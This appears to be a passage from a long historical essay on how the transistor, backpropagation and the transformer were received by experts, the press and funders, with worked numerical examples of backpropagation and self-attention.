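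On December 23 Bardeen and Brattain demonstrated the transistor to Bell's executives. Brattain wrote in his notebook that the circuit had been "actually spoken over", meaning that it had carried someone's voice.

### Half a year of secrecy

Bell's managers treated the result as important from the start. According to Laws's *The Surface State Job* (2022), the company's patent lawyers began work within days of Christmas. Shockley, frustrated that he was not one of the inventors, worked alone for a month on a better version and had the idea for it on January 23, 1948. Brattain later recalled that in November 1947 he had sworn the colleagues in his carpool to secrecy about an earlier result.

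Bell told nobody outside the company except the military about the transistor until June 30, 1948, about six and a half months after its invention. By then it had prepared its patent applications. Bray reports that Bardeen and Brattain spent those months worrying that Purdue University would publish first. They had reason to worry, because their own apparatus depended on Purdue's work. On December 8, 1947, they had replaced their silicon with a slab of a type of germanium that Purdue had developed (Riordan and Hoddeson 1997).

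### Page 46 and a magazine cover

Ralph Bown, Bell's research director, presented the transistor at a press conference in New York. Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022) describes him standing beside a giant model and telling reporters that the device could do nearly everything a vacuum tube could, and some things a tube could not. The reporters listened through headphones to his voice, amplified by transistors, and heard a radio that worked without tubes. A spokesman told them that the invention might "have far-reaching significance in electronics and electrical communication", according to Computer History Museum's *1947*.

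The next day the *New York Times* gave the transistor a few paragraphs at the end of a column called "The News of Radio", on page 46. The Associated Press's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* (1987) put the report's length at four and a half inches. According to Laws, the report came below an announcement about the sponsor of a soap opera.

Reporters had little to work with, though historians often present the coverage as a blunder. PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) describes the presentation as long and technical, with little about uses beyond replacing vacuum tubes. According to AIP's news item, Bell had not begun even pilot production, could not estimate a price, and admitted that the device was noisier than a tube. A radio column was a reasonable place to report a new radio component that nobody could buy. The *Times* also judged the news's importance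 correctly for readers in 1948, who would have to wait six years for a transistor radio.

Engineers and physicists got more information about the transistor. *Physical Review* published three short papers by Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley in July. In September the trade journal *Electronics* put the three men on its cover with the caption "Revolutionary amplifier: the crystal triode". Bell's publicity department had posed Shockley at the apparatus with the two inventors, Bardeen and Brattain, standing behind him. Brattain later said the company had ordered that nobody photograph the inventors without Shockley.

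Bell also held a demonstration for scientists on July 20. Lee De Forest, who had invented the amplifying vacuum tube, stayed away, joking that he couldn't attend the wake of his own invention. He understood that the transistor would replace the tube.

### Purdue's missed discovery

Seymour Benzer of Purdue was among those who did attend. According to PBS, he walked up to Brattain after the demonstration, shaking his head, and said, "We had no idea of this."

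Purdue's physicists had seen several signs of it. They had worked on germanium since 1942 to make better components for radar. Ralph Bray, who was a graduate student there, explained in 1997 what the group had missed. When he measured the resistance of germanium near a metal point, he found it was 10 to 100 times lower than it should have been. Another member, H. J. Yearian, noticed that the group's rectifiers, which let current through in only one direction, became less efficient at high frequencies.

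Both effects came from the process that makes the transistor work, in which a metal point pushes holes into the germanium, where they carry extra current. In Yearian's experiment, a single contact fed in holes when the voltage swung one way and drew some of them back when it reversed. Bell's transistor used two wires to do these jobs at the same time. The Purdue group described the anomalies in a widely circulated report and discussed them with visitors, including some from Bell, but nobody could explain them. Bray says he understood his own results only after Bell announced the transistor.

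Goodspeed had likewise understood his X-ray image of the coins only after Roentgen's paper came out. Bray gave his account much later, but the anomalies appear in the group's report from the 1940s, so he did not reconstruct them from memory.

Benzer, one of the few people who appear in both stories, turned from semiconductors to biology and, as Olby mentions, redirected his research to follow up the double helix. By 1955 he had mapped a gene of a bacterial virus almost down to the distance between neighboring bases.

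Bell also had competitors it knew less about. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, made a reliable transistor of nearly the same design in June 1948. According to Bunk, a website that republishes writing on history, Bell's announcement about a week later astounded them. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory mistakenly believed it had done the same thing and proposed a joint announcement. In 1987 Shockley told the Associated Press that without him the transistor would have arrived less than five years later than it did.

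Those facts support the view that no single insight is decisive, at least on the question of Bell's priority. If Bardeen and Brattain had failed, the field would probably still have had the point-contact transistor by the end of 1948. The Paris group would then have had to turn it into a product, which was a much larger job.

### What manufacturers still lacked

The 1948 transistor was delicate and hard to produce consistently because it depended on two hair-thin wires pressed against a germanium crystal exactly the right distance apart. The germanium was also of poor quality. Purdue's wartime ingots had been good enough for radar parts, but they consisted of many small crystals and varied from place to place. Foreign atoms change how many electrons and holes a semiconductor contains, so devices cut from uneven material behave differently.

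Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell, addressed this problem by pulling large single crystals from molten germanium. He lowered a seed crystal into the melt and slowly raised it, so that the liquid solidified onto the seed. In 1950 and 1951 his colleague William Pfann added zone refining, in which a narrow molten band travels along a bar of germanium and sweeps most of the impurities to one end. *Electronic materials with a wide band gap* calls the growth of such crystals the origin of today's semiconductor industry. By that standard, growing them was a second breakthrough, though few people outside the industry have heard of it.

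The other missing piece was Shockley's design, the junction transistor, which did away with the wires. It had three layers of semiconductor with different electrical properties, and transistor action took place inside the crystal instead of at its surface. It was more reliable, used power more efficiently and was easier to make in quantity, but it needed crystals of a quality that did not yet exist. Shockley had the idea in January 1948, after about a month's work, but Bell did not announce a working device until July 1951.

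Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, began producing transistors at its Allentown, Pennsylvania, factory on October 1, 1951. Laws reports that by mid-1952 the company was making more than 6,000 point-contact transistors a month, mostly for telephone switching and hearing aids.

AT&T also sold licenses to other manufacturers for $25,000, as an advance on royalties. It invited the buyers to a symposium on the transistor itself in September 1951 and to another on how to make it in April 1952. Engineers called the published proceedings "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The Linda Hall Library notes that the government at first kept the second set of proceedings secret for national security, and that the armed forces were among those asking for transistors. Military buyers accepted the transistor's high price because it saved space and weight.

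The transistor reached consumers in a hearing aid in 1952 and in the Regency TR-1 radio in 1954. The radio cost $49.95 and performed worse than other portable models, but more than 100,000 people bought one. But AT&T did not open its first commercial electronic telephone exchange, the goal of Kelly's program, until 1965.

Even people inside Bell did not foresee what the transistor would lead to. Ian Ross, who joined the company's transistor work in the early 1950s and later became its president, recalled in 1987 that they had talked of it as a better replacement for the relay and the vacuum tube. The larger consequences came from shrinking transistors and packing many onto one piece of silicon, which nobody could do in 1948. Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956, nearly nine years after the first demonstration and before most of those consequences.

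### Grades for each group

The documents support these grades:

| Group | Double helix | Transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverers | Judged it important at once; called it unproved in print | Judged it important and acted on it within days |
| Specialists | Judged it important and acted on it before or within days of publication | Accepted it as true and judged it important within weeks of the announcement |
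| Wider field | Noticed it from 1953; many biochemists accepted it only in the late 1950s | Judged it important by September 1948; acted on it from 1951 |
| Press | Noticed it in May 1953; one magazine judged it important in December | Noticed it in July 1948 |
| Officials and funders | A charity acted on it in April 1953 by paying for Watson's trip | The military acted on it by the early 1950s |

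None of these groups clearly judged either result decisive within a year. Pauling came closest by ranking the structure above other recent work, but he did not write that biology would have taken a different course without it. The earliest such forecast for DNA in Olby's evidence comes from a 1956 lecture by the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who expected genetic chemistry to become in time "an integrating core for cellular biochemistry". A clear sign that the transistor was judged decisive came in 1958, when Thomas Watson Jr. decided that IBM would no longer design computers with vacuum tubes. Specialists quickly saw that both results were important, but judging them decisive took several years and other people's work.

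The two cases differ most in how soon the wider field judged the result important. Electronics engineers took about ten weeks with the transistor, while many biochemists took years with the double helix. The engineers used vacuum tubes every day and knew their faults, so they could tell from a news item how valuable a replacement would be. Most biochemists did not see the structure of DNA as their problem. Before the double helix was published, Pauling, who had been trying to solve the structure himself, judged it very probably right. Fruton's textbook still called it speculation nearly four years later.

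## How backpropagation was received

Computer scientists had backpropagation for more than forty years before most of them agreed it was decisive. During that time several people discovered it independently, a generation of researchers celebrated it, and most of the field then gave it up. The method barely changed, but the available data and computing power grew. Early users had too little of both, so the history of backpropagation is a good test of whether people can see a result's importance before the resources it needs exist.

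### What backpropagation does

A neural network is a program made of simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, usually passes the sum through a fixed curve, and sends the result to the next layer. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Programmers train the network instead of choosing the weights themselves. They show it examples with known answers, measure its error with a formula called the loss, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.

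The smallest possible example has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no curves. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2. The hidden unit's value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer (the target) is 0, the loss is ½(output − target)² = 0.5. Backpropagation starts from this error and works backward:

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, which is 1.
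2. If the second weight grows slightly, the output grows 0.5 times as much, because the hidden value is 0.5. The second weight's gradient is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
3. If the hidden value grows slightly, the output grows twice as much, because the second weight is 2. The loss therefore changes with the hidden value at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2.
4. If the first weight grows slightly, the hidden value grows by the same amount, because the input is 1. The first weight's gradient is therefore 2 × 1 = 2.

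Both gradients are positive, so both weights should shrink. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient gives weights of 0.3 and 1.95, which lower the output from 1 to 0.585 and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.17. Training repeats this step over many examples, a procedure called gradient descent.

One could also find the gradients by changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs per adjustment. Backpropagation reuses intermediate results, as the example uses the output's error for both weights, and gets every gradient from one run forward and one backward. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), the mathematician Andreas Griewank quotes a colleague's 1982 observation that evaluating a function and all its gradients usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as evaluating the function alone,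 however many variables there are.

### A method with many discoverers

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, but he could reliably train only one layer of its weights. By 1962 he was using rules of thumb to send errors back to the earlier layer, a procedure he called "back-propagating". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what a single trainable layer can do. For instance, it cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. They offered no proof about networks with more trainable layers, but their intuition was that extending the work to them would be "sterile".

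Researchers badly wanted a way to train hidden layers. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* quotes Bernard Widrow, who built a rival to the perceptron, recalling decades later that his group would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Liu blames the failure to find it sooner first on bad luck and then on a belief about biology. Researchers thought that a real neuron either fires or stays silent, so they built units that output only 0 or 1. A slight change in a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't show how to adjust the weight. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly.

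Most AI researchers were not paying attention to this approach. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge later reread the three-volume *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (1981–1982) and found gradient descent described in one sentence, as "hill climbing".

People in other fields repeatedly found the method for their own purposes. Control engineers had equivalent mathematics by the early 1960s, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber documents in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the method in its modern form in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and he claimed nothing about learning or neural networks. Griewank writes that Linnainmaa first published some of the results in English in 1976. He says they drew little response until the late 1980s, when he rediscovered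 the method himself and then telephoned Linnainmaa.

Paul Werbos proposed backpropagation for neural networks around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. In a 1993 interview he said that his committee first doubted the mathematics and later called the idea "too trivial and simple to be worthy of a Harvard Ph.D." He also asked Minsky for support, and recalled that Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons produced only 1s and 0s. Werbos was aggrieved and speaking two decades later, but Minsky had partly confirmed his account in an interview published in 1991. Minsky recalled that Werbos had thought of the idea. He called it trivial and slow, and added, "I didn't consider it practical."

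Werbos finally got his degree in 1974 with a thesis that used backpropagation to fit a model of nationalism and political communication and mentioned neural networks only briefly. In 1975 he lent the thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who later admitted leaving it under a pile of other papers. According to Schmidhuber, the first explicit application to neural networks was in a paper that Werbos presented in 1981.

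David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out his own version of backpropagation in 1982 while trying to extend Widrow's training rule to hidden layers. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each described another in 1985.

Rumelhart then had trouble convincing his own collaborators. Geoffrey Hinton, who was working with him on a book about neural networks, first argued that the method could not work, then that it would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though much better sets exist. Hinton preferred his own method, the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random. Rumelhart had doubts too. He prepared slides on both backpropagation and another method for a 1983 meeting, and at the last minute he chose to present the other method.

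Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's partner on the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation and quickly found it about ten times faster than their method. Hinton returned to it only after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. He asked his students to program it, and when they all refused, he did it himself in a weekend. On the first test, he saw an unfamiliar pattern of weights and concluded that "backpropagation's not that good after all". Then he noticed that the network's error was zero. Hinton told this story at his own expense in the 1990s.

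*Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method famous, appeared in *Nature* in October 1986. In it, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams called backpropagation a new learning procedure and stressed that its hidden units "come to represent important features of the task". This means the network works out for itself how to describe a problem, which programmers previously had to do by hand. In a longer book chapter that year, they made the stronger claims that the method "leads to solutions in virtually every case" and that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about networks with several layers had been misplaced.

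### The dispute over credit

In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues cited LeCun's 1985 work but neither Werbos nor Linnainmaa. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's version only after finding their own, and few people appreciated Werbos's version until Parker came across it. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied it, and no document settles the question, but he conceded in a 1995 interview that "maybe we should have done better scholarship".

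The argument resumed when Schmidhuber complained that the 2019 Honda Prize credited Hinton with other people's invention. Hinton answered on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He had already said in a 2018 interview that many people had invented it before 1986, a remark quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

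How long neural network specialists took to recognize backpropagation depends on which date counts as its discovery. They took sixteen years counting from Linnainmaa's work, but he was not writing for them. They took twelve years from Werbos's thesis, four from Rumelhart's derivation, and only months from the *Nature* paper. Backpropagation is also a clear example of what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently by more than one person.

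### The boom

Interest in neural networks was rising before the *Nature* paper. A meeting on them in Santa Barbara drew 60 people in 1985, and its successor in Snowbird, Utah, drew 160 in April 1986. The physicist John Hopfield had attracted many of these newcomers with a different kind of network, so backpropagation was only partly responsible for what followed. The first big conference, in San Diego in June 1987, had 1,500 participants, and the next year's had 2,200. By then backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with hidden layers. Widrow returned to the field, and in 1990 he and a colleague called the method's publication "unquestionably" the field's most influential development in a decade.

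The showpiece for backpropagation was NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud. It had 18,629 weights, and Sejnowski later recalled being told that with so many, it would memorize its examples without learning anything general. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, NETtalk pronounced those words with 95% accuracy and new text from the same speaker with 78% accuracy. A commercial program built from handwritten rules still did better, but it had taken years to develop, compared with a summer for NETtalk.

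The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a study of neural networks in October 1987. Jasper Lupo, who sponsored the study, told the 1988 conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". His team proposed spending $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, less than a third as much per year.

Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, explained the decision more carefully. In 1988 he called the program a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems even though small networks did little on small ones, and he said the theory wasn't good enough to support that belief. Whether large networks would do well on large problems was the right question, and Fields funded experiments because nobody could answer it.

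### What the critics got right

Minsky and Papert replied to the boom in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They thought enthusiasts had mistaken backpropagation for a new kind of learning when it was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". Researchers had known since the 1950s that hill climbing, or improvement by small steps, solves easy problems but usually becomes impractical on harder ones.

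Minsky and Papert took their best example from Rumelhart's own chapter. A small network had learned to tell whether an odd number of its four inputs were on. There are only 16 possible patterns, but the network had to be shown each one 2,825 times, or 45,200 trials in all. They asked whether that result was good or bad, and said nobody could tell without knowing why it took so many trials.

Several of these objections were sound. The method did need an enormous number of trials, which was a serious drawback on the computers of the time. Nobody had proved which problems it could solve, and it sometimes failed on problems that had a solution. A few small successes did not justify the claim that it worked in virtually every case. Minsky and Papert were also correct that it only computes a gradient, although the field turned out to need a way to compute millions of gradients efficiently.

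Minsky and Papert were wrong to expect the method to deteriorate as problems grew. Liu notes that in very large networks the local minima are almost as good as the best solution. But Minsky and Papert were extrapolating from three decades of experience with hill climbing, and nobody in 1988 could train a network large enough to check. Tomaso Poggio, a leading vision researcher at MIT, compared neural networks to a virus that infects brain scientists every twenty years, and in 1988 he thought they might well "go the way of perceptrons".

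Supporters of neural networks have often blamed Minsky and Papert for stifling the field early on. Papert mocked that account in his essay *One AI or Many?*, now on the website Daily Papert, by retelling it as Snow White, with Minsky and himself as the huntsman. Their 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* did little to slow the neural network boom, and the decline that followed had other causes.

### The decline

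At first backpropagation did well in practice. Around 1989 LeCun used it to train a network to recognize handwritten digits. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls this a major breakthrough, but also says that getting networks to work depended on tricks nobody could explain, which limited the networks' appeal.

Adding layers made the trouble worse. Most researchers used the sigmoid, a smooth curve whose slope is at most ¼. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer, so ten layers shrink it to less than a millionth of its original size unless large weights make up for it. The early layers then learn almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, identified this problem, known as the vanishing gradient, in 1991. It gave practical support to Minsky and Papert's suspicion that the method would struggle with bigger tasks, though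 they had not named this particular problem.

Backpropagation then faced a rival, the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary is a well-understood problem with a single best solution, so users did not have to worry about local minima. Hinton recalled in 2018 that support vector machines did better on handwritten digits, a specialty of backpropagation, and that machine learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation" as a result. Psychologists continued to use backpropagation.

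Léon Bottou, a researcher who started out during the boom, writes in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* (2017) that neural network research died again and reappeared two decades later. LeCun, Hinton and their colleague Yoshua Bengio have said that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" networks like LeCun's until 2012. They might exaggerate because their own work was neglected, but the contest entries of 2010 and 2011 support their account.

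### AlexNet

In 2009 Jia Deng and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that paid workers had labeled by hand. Most earlier collections held only tens of thousands of images. From 2010 ImageNet's creators ran an annual contest in which each team trained a program on about 1.2 million of the images and then used it to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

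In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet competition with a network that became known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network was similar to LeCun's digit reader but larger, with eight layers and 60 million weights, about 3,200 times as many as NETtalk had. They trained it with backpropagation on two graphics processors, chips that were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

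Even 1.2 million labeled images were not much for setting 60 million weights. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the labels supplied roughly 12 million bits in total. A collection of 50,000 images labeled the same way would have supplied half a million. To get more out of the data, Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. During training, they randomly switched off half the units in some layers so that no unit could rely on particular others.

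Researchers replaced the sigmoid with a simpler curve that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive number, so it doesn't shrink the signal for those inputs. In one test, a network using it reached the same error six times faster than one with a conventional curve. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* traces this curve back to 1969.

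AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Some accounts give AlexNet 16.4%, the score of a version trained only on the contest's own images. The runner-up had done slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the established approach had stopped improving. The winning scores come mainly from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts the error rate of a trained human at about 5%:

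| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Conventional method | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Conventional method | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Vision researchers changed their methods almost at once after AlexNet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep (many-layered) network in the ImageNet challenge in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers call 2012 a turning point and report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep networks of the same type. By 2014 almost all entries did. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited AlexNet with having "precipitated the rapid adoption of deep learning" by vision researchers.

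Computer vision researchers took about a year to act on AlexNet, after neglecting backpropagation, the method used to train it, for more than a decade. In 1986, it was unclear how useful backpropagation would be. The ImageNet contest measured its usefulness with a score that everyone in the field had already agreed to respect.

### Whether the experts missed it

It is fair to say that before 1982, experts failed to recognize a decisive idea in front of them. Training hidden layers was a famous open problem, and researchers already had everything they needed for a modest solution. Papert made this point in an interview published in 1991, saying that the 1986 experiments were small enough to run on a home computer and that anybody could have done them in the 1960s. A mistaken picture of neurons and a distrust of hill climbing held researchers back. Werbos's committee and Minsky both rejected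 the method after hearing it explained, although Minsky's doubts about its practicality on the computers of 1970 were reasonable.

In the 1990s, backpropagation is best seen as important but not yet decisive. It was slow, hard to use and worse than its main rival on a standard test, so a researcher who switched to support vector machines was following the evidence. Its later success required large sets of labeled images and fast, cheap processors, much as the transistor had needed pure crystals. *Five Months in Munich*, by akmaier, makes a similar argument about other ideas that Schmidhuber's group published in 1991. Many of them closely match parts of today's systems, but they became powerful only after decades of scaling and a steep fall in the cost of computing.

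The critics' main mistake was to assume that because backpropagation did not yet work on large problems, it never would. It is unclear how much this delayed progress. Most of what backpropagation still needed came from people with no stake in neural networks. Gamers paid for the graphics processors, and the photographs came from the web. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition three years after the dataset was released, so disbelief can't have delayed the result by much once the processors and photographs were available. DARPA might have funded larger experiments around 1990 if it had been bolder, but computers as powerful as those of 2012 did not yet exist.

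The believers' success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because other researchers persisted for decades with ideas that came to nothing, and few people interview them. Even Hinton believed in neural networks in general more than in backpropagation. In 1995 he was still a little disappointed in backpropagation because he found Boltzmann machines more intellectually satisfying.

Hinton himself may not have foreseen what his approach would lead to. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983 and reported that some people touted networks like his as the "new wave in AI". In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), Wright says he had assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. He doubts that even Hinton fully grasped then that a network could learn them from text alone.

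In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The award came 38 years after the *Nature* paper, compared with nineteen months for Bednorz and Müller. Rumelhart had died in 2011 and was ineligible because the prize is not awarded to dead candidates. Artibrains' *Learning by Backpropagating Errors* describes backpropagation as central to Hinton's share, but the committee's announcement concentrated on the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton had always preferred.

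## How the transformer was received

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a new neural network design. Specialists saw its value within weeks, whereas they had taken years to see the value of backpropagation. But another company, OpenAI, used the transformer to build the best-known AI product in the world more than five years later. The case therefore tests whether people who see that a result is important act on it.

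### Reading one word at a time

Before the transformer, the leading networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent neural network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, stored as a list of numbers, after each word. This design had two weaknesses.

The first problem was the distance between related words. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's public announcement of the work, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the" and ends in either "road" or "river". The last word determines what "bank" means, but a recurrent network has to process every word in between before it can resolve the ambiguity. The more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn, for much the same reason that error signals faded in the many-layered networks of the 1990s.

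The second weakness was speed. The summary after the hundredth word depends on the summary after the ninety-ninth, so a computer has to work them out in order. Recurrent networks therefore make poor use of graphics processors, which are fast because they do many calculations in parallel.

### How attention works

The transformer has no running summary. It compares every word in a text with every other word directly, in an operation that researchers call self-attention. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Matching one word's query against another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation in one line:

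Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the length of each key. The softmax function turns scores into weights.

We can work through the arithmetic for the phrase "the river bank" using invented numbers. Suppose each key has four numbers, so √dₖ is 2, and the query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each value has two numbers, which represent how much a word relates to water and to money.

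| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The network computes a score by multiplying the query and the key position by position and adding up the results, so "river" scores 2 × 2 = 4. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each halved score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their sum to get the weights. The weighted average of the values is (0.79, 0.12), so "bank", which began as an even mixture of water and money, is mostly about water after one step.

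A real transformer learns its numbers by backpropagation, and nobody labels them. The standard 2017 version used 512 numbers for each word, made eight sets of comparisons in parallel, and repeated the process through six layers. The network also adds a code for each word's position, because a weighted average alone could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that one word takes nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make the gradients too small to learn from.

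### Why training became cheap to scale

A self-attention layer can compare all the words in a text at the same time, so it needs only a small, fixed number of sequential steps at any length. A recurrent layer processes words in order, so a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 sequential steps no matter how many processors are available. Researchers can therefore train larger transformers on more text by spreading the work over more chips.

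Self-attention also takes less arithmetic than a recurrent layer on short texts. Its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent layer's grows with the square of the number of values that represent each word. Compared with a recurrent layer, a self-attention layer with 512 values per word does about a tenth as much arithmetic on a 50-word sentence and about ten times as much on a 5,000-word document.

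A transformer still writes its output one word at a time. But during training the correct text is already known, so the network can practice predicting every word at once. Researchers only have to hide the later words from each prediction.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. They scored it with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. These were their figures for English to German:

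| System | BLEU | Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 77 |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 23 |

The standard transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier result with about a twenty-third of the computation. The advantage was less clear in English-to-French translation, where the standard model scored below its main rivals and only the large model beat every earlier single model.

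### The forerunners

Most of the transformer's parts already existed. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation by adding it to a recurrent network, which could then draw on particular words of the original sentence. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata applied attention within a single text, which is called self-attention, but kept the recurrent network. The same year Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google, including Uszkoreit, published a model for comparing two sentences that used attention without any recurrence.

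Other laboratories were also trying to stop processing text one word at a time. Facebook researchers published ConvS2S a month before the transformer. It used convolutions, the operation in AlexNet's image layers, to process all positions at once, but it needed more steps to connect words that were farther apart.

Google's team contributed the finding that attention alone was enough. Llion Jones, one of the eight authors, recalled in 2024 that they had started "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that it began to improve instead. NVIDIA published his remark in its account of a reunion of seven of the eight. Jones was speaking seven years after the paper appeared, but his account fits the title they chose at the time, "Attention Is All You Need."

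This record partly supports the view that no single insight is decisive, because the transformer's components were public and competitors were working on the same bottleneck. But it doesn't show that anyone else was about to combine them. Attention had been available for three years, and almost everyone who used it had kept the recurrent network.

### What the reviewers wrote

All three reviews of the transformer paper were favorable, though in a popular version of the story the reviewers failed to see its importance. NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2017, posted the reviews online.

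Reviewer 1 called the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to have a "significant impact on the field of NLP [natural language processing] almost instantly". The reviewer said the work was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate it. Reviewer 1 had also spent a long time rebuilding the system from the paper and its published code. The reviewer complained that some settings appeared only in the code, and warned that the schedule for adjusting the learning rate "seems to really matter".

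Reviewer 1 also thought that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly new, but did not mark the paper down for this. The reviewer saw the achievement as combining the techniques and getting the details right, which is a fair description of what earlier work had left to do.

Reviewer 2 praised "an entirely novel architecture" and the record scores, but asked for a proper mathematical definition of the parallel comparisons, tests of statistical significance and a separate test on long sentences. Reviewer 3 found the paper clear and hoped for a longer version. Reviewer 2 estimated the improvement over earlier work at about one BLEU point, but the table above shows two. In the abstract on the conference's website, Vaswani and colleagues reported a score of 27.5 instead of 28.4, so the reviewers probably judged an earlier, slightly weaker result.

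The reviewers wrote within about three months of the paper's release. By then Reviewer 1 had personally checked the result, accepted it, and judged it important. The remark about people replicating it suggests that other specialists were acting on it too.

All three reviewers discussed only translation, parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) and language processing in general. None predicted that a transformer might hold a conversation, write a program or perform a task it hadn't been trained for.

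### What the authors foresaw

The authors looked further beyond text than the reviewers did. Their paper ends with a plan to apply the transformer to "input and output modalities other than text", such as images, audio and video. Uszkoreit wrote in the announcement of August 31, 2017, that work on images and video had already begun. The authors also had some evidence that the design was general. With little adaptation, it beat all but one of the earlier systems at parsing, a task for which researchers had spent decades building specialized programs.

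Two authors have since described larger ambitions. Ashish Vaswani recalled "seeking a universal model" that would combine all kinds of data, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023). Aidan Gomez said at the 2024 reunion that this goal had been there "on day zero". Both spoke after ChatGPT had made the transformer famous, but the paper's last paragraph supports their accounts, at least on the range of data.

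That paragraph does not mention what would happen if someone made the network hundreds of times larger. "Attention Is All You Need" does compare networks of different sizes. On a development set of German sentences, a network with 36 million weights scored 23.7, the standard network with 65 million scored 25.8, and the largest, which had 213 million and trained for three times as many steps, scored 26.4. The paper says that, "as expected, bigger models are better".

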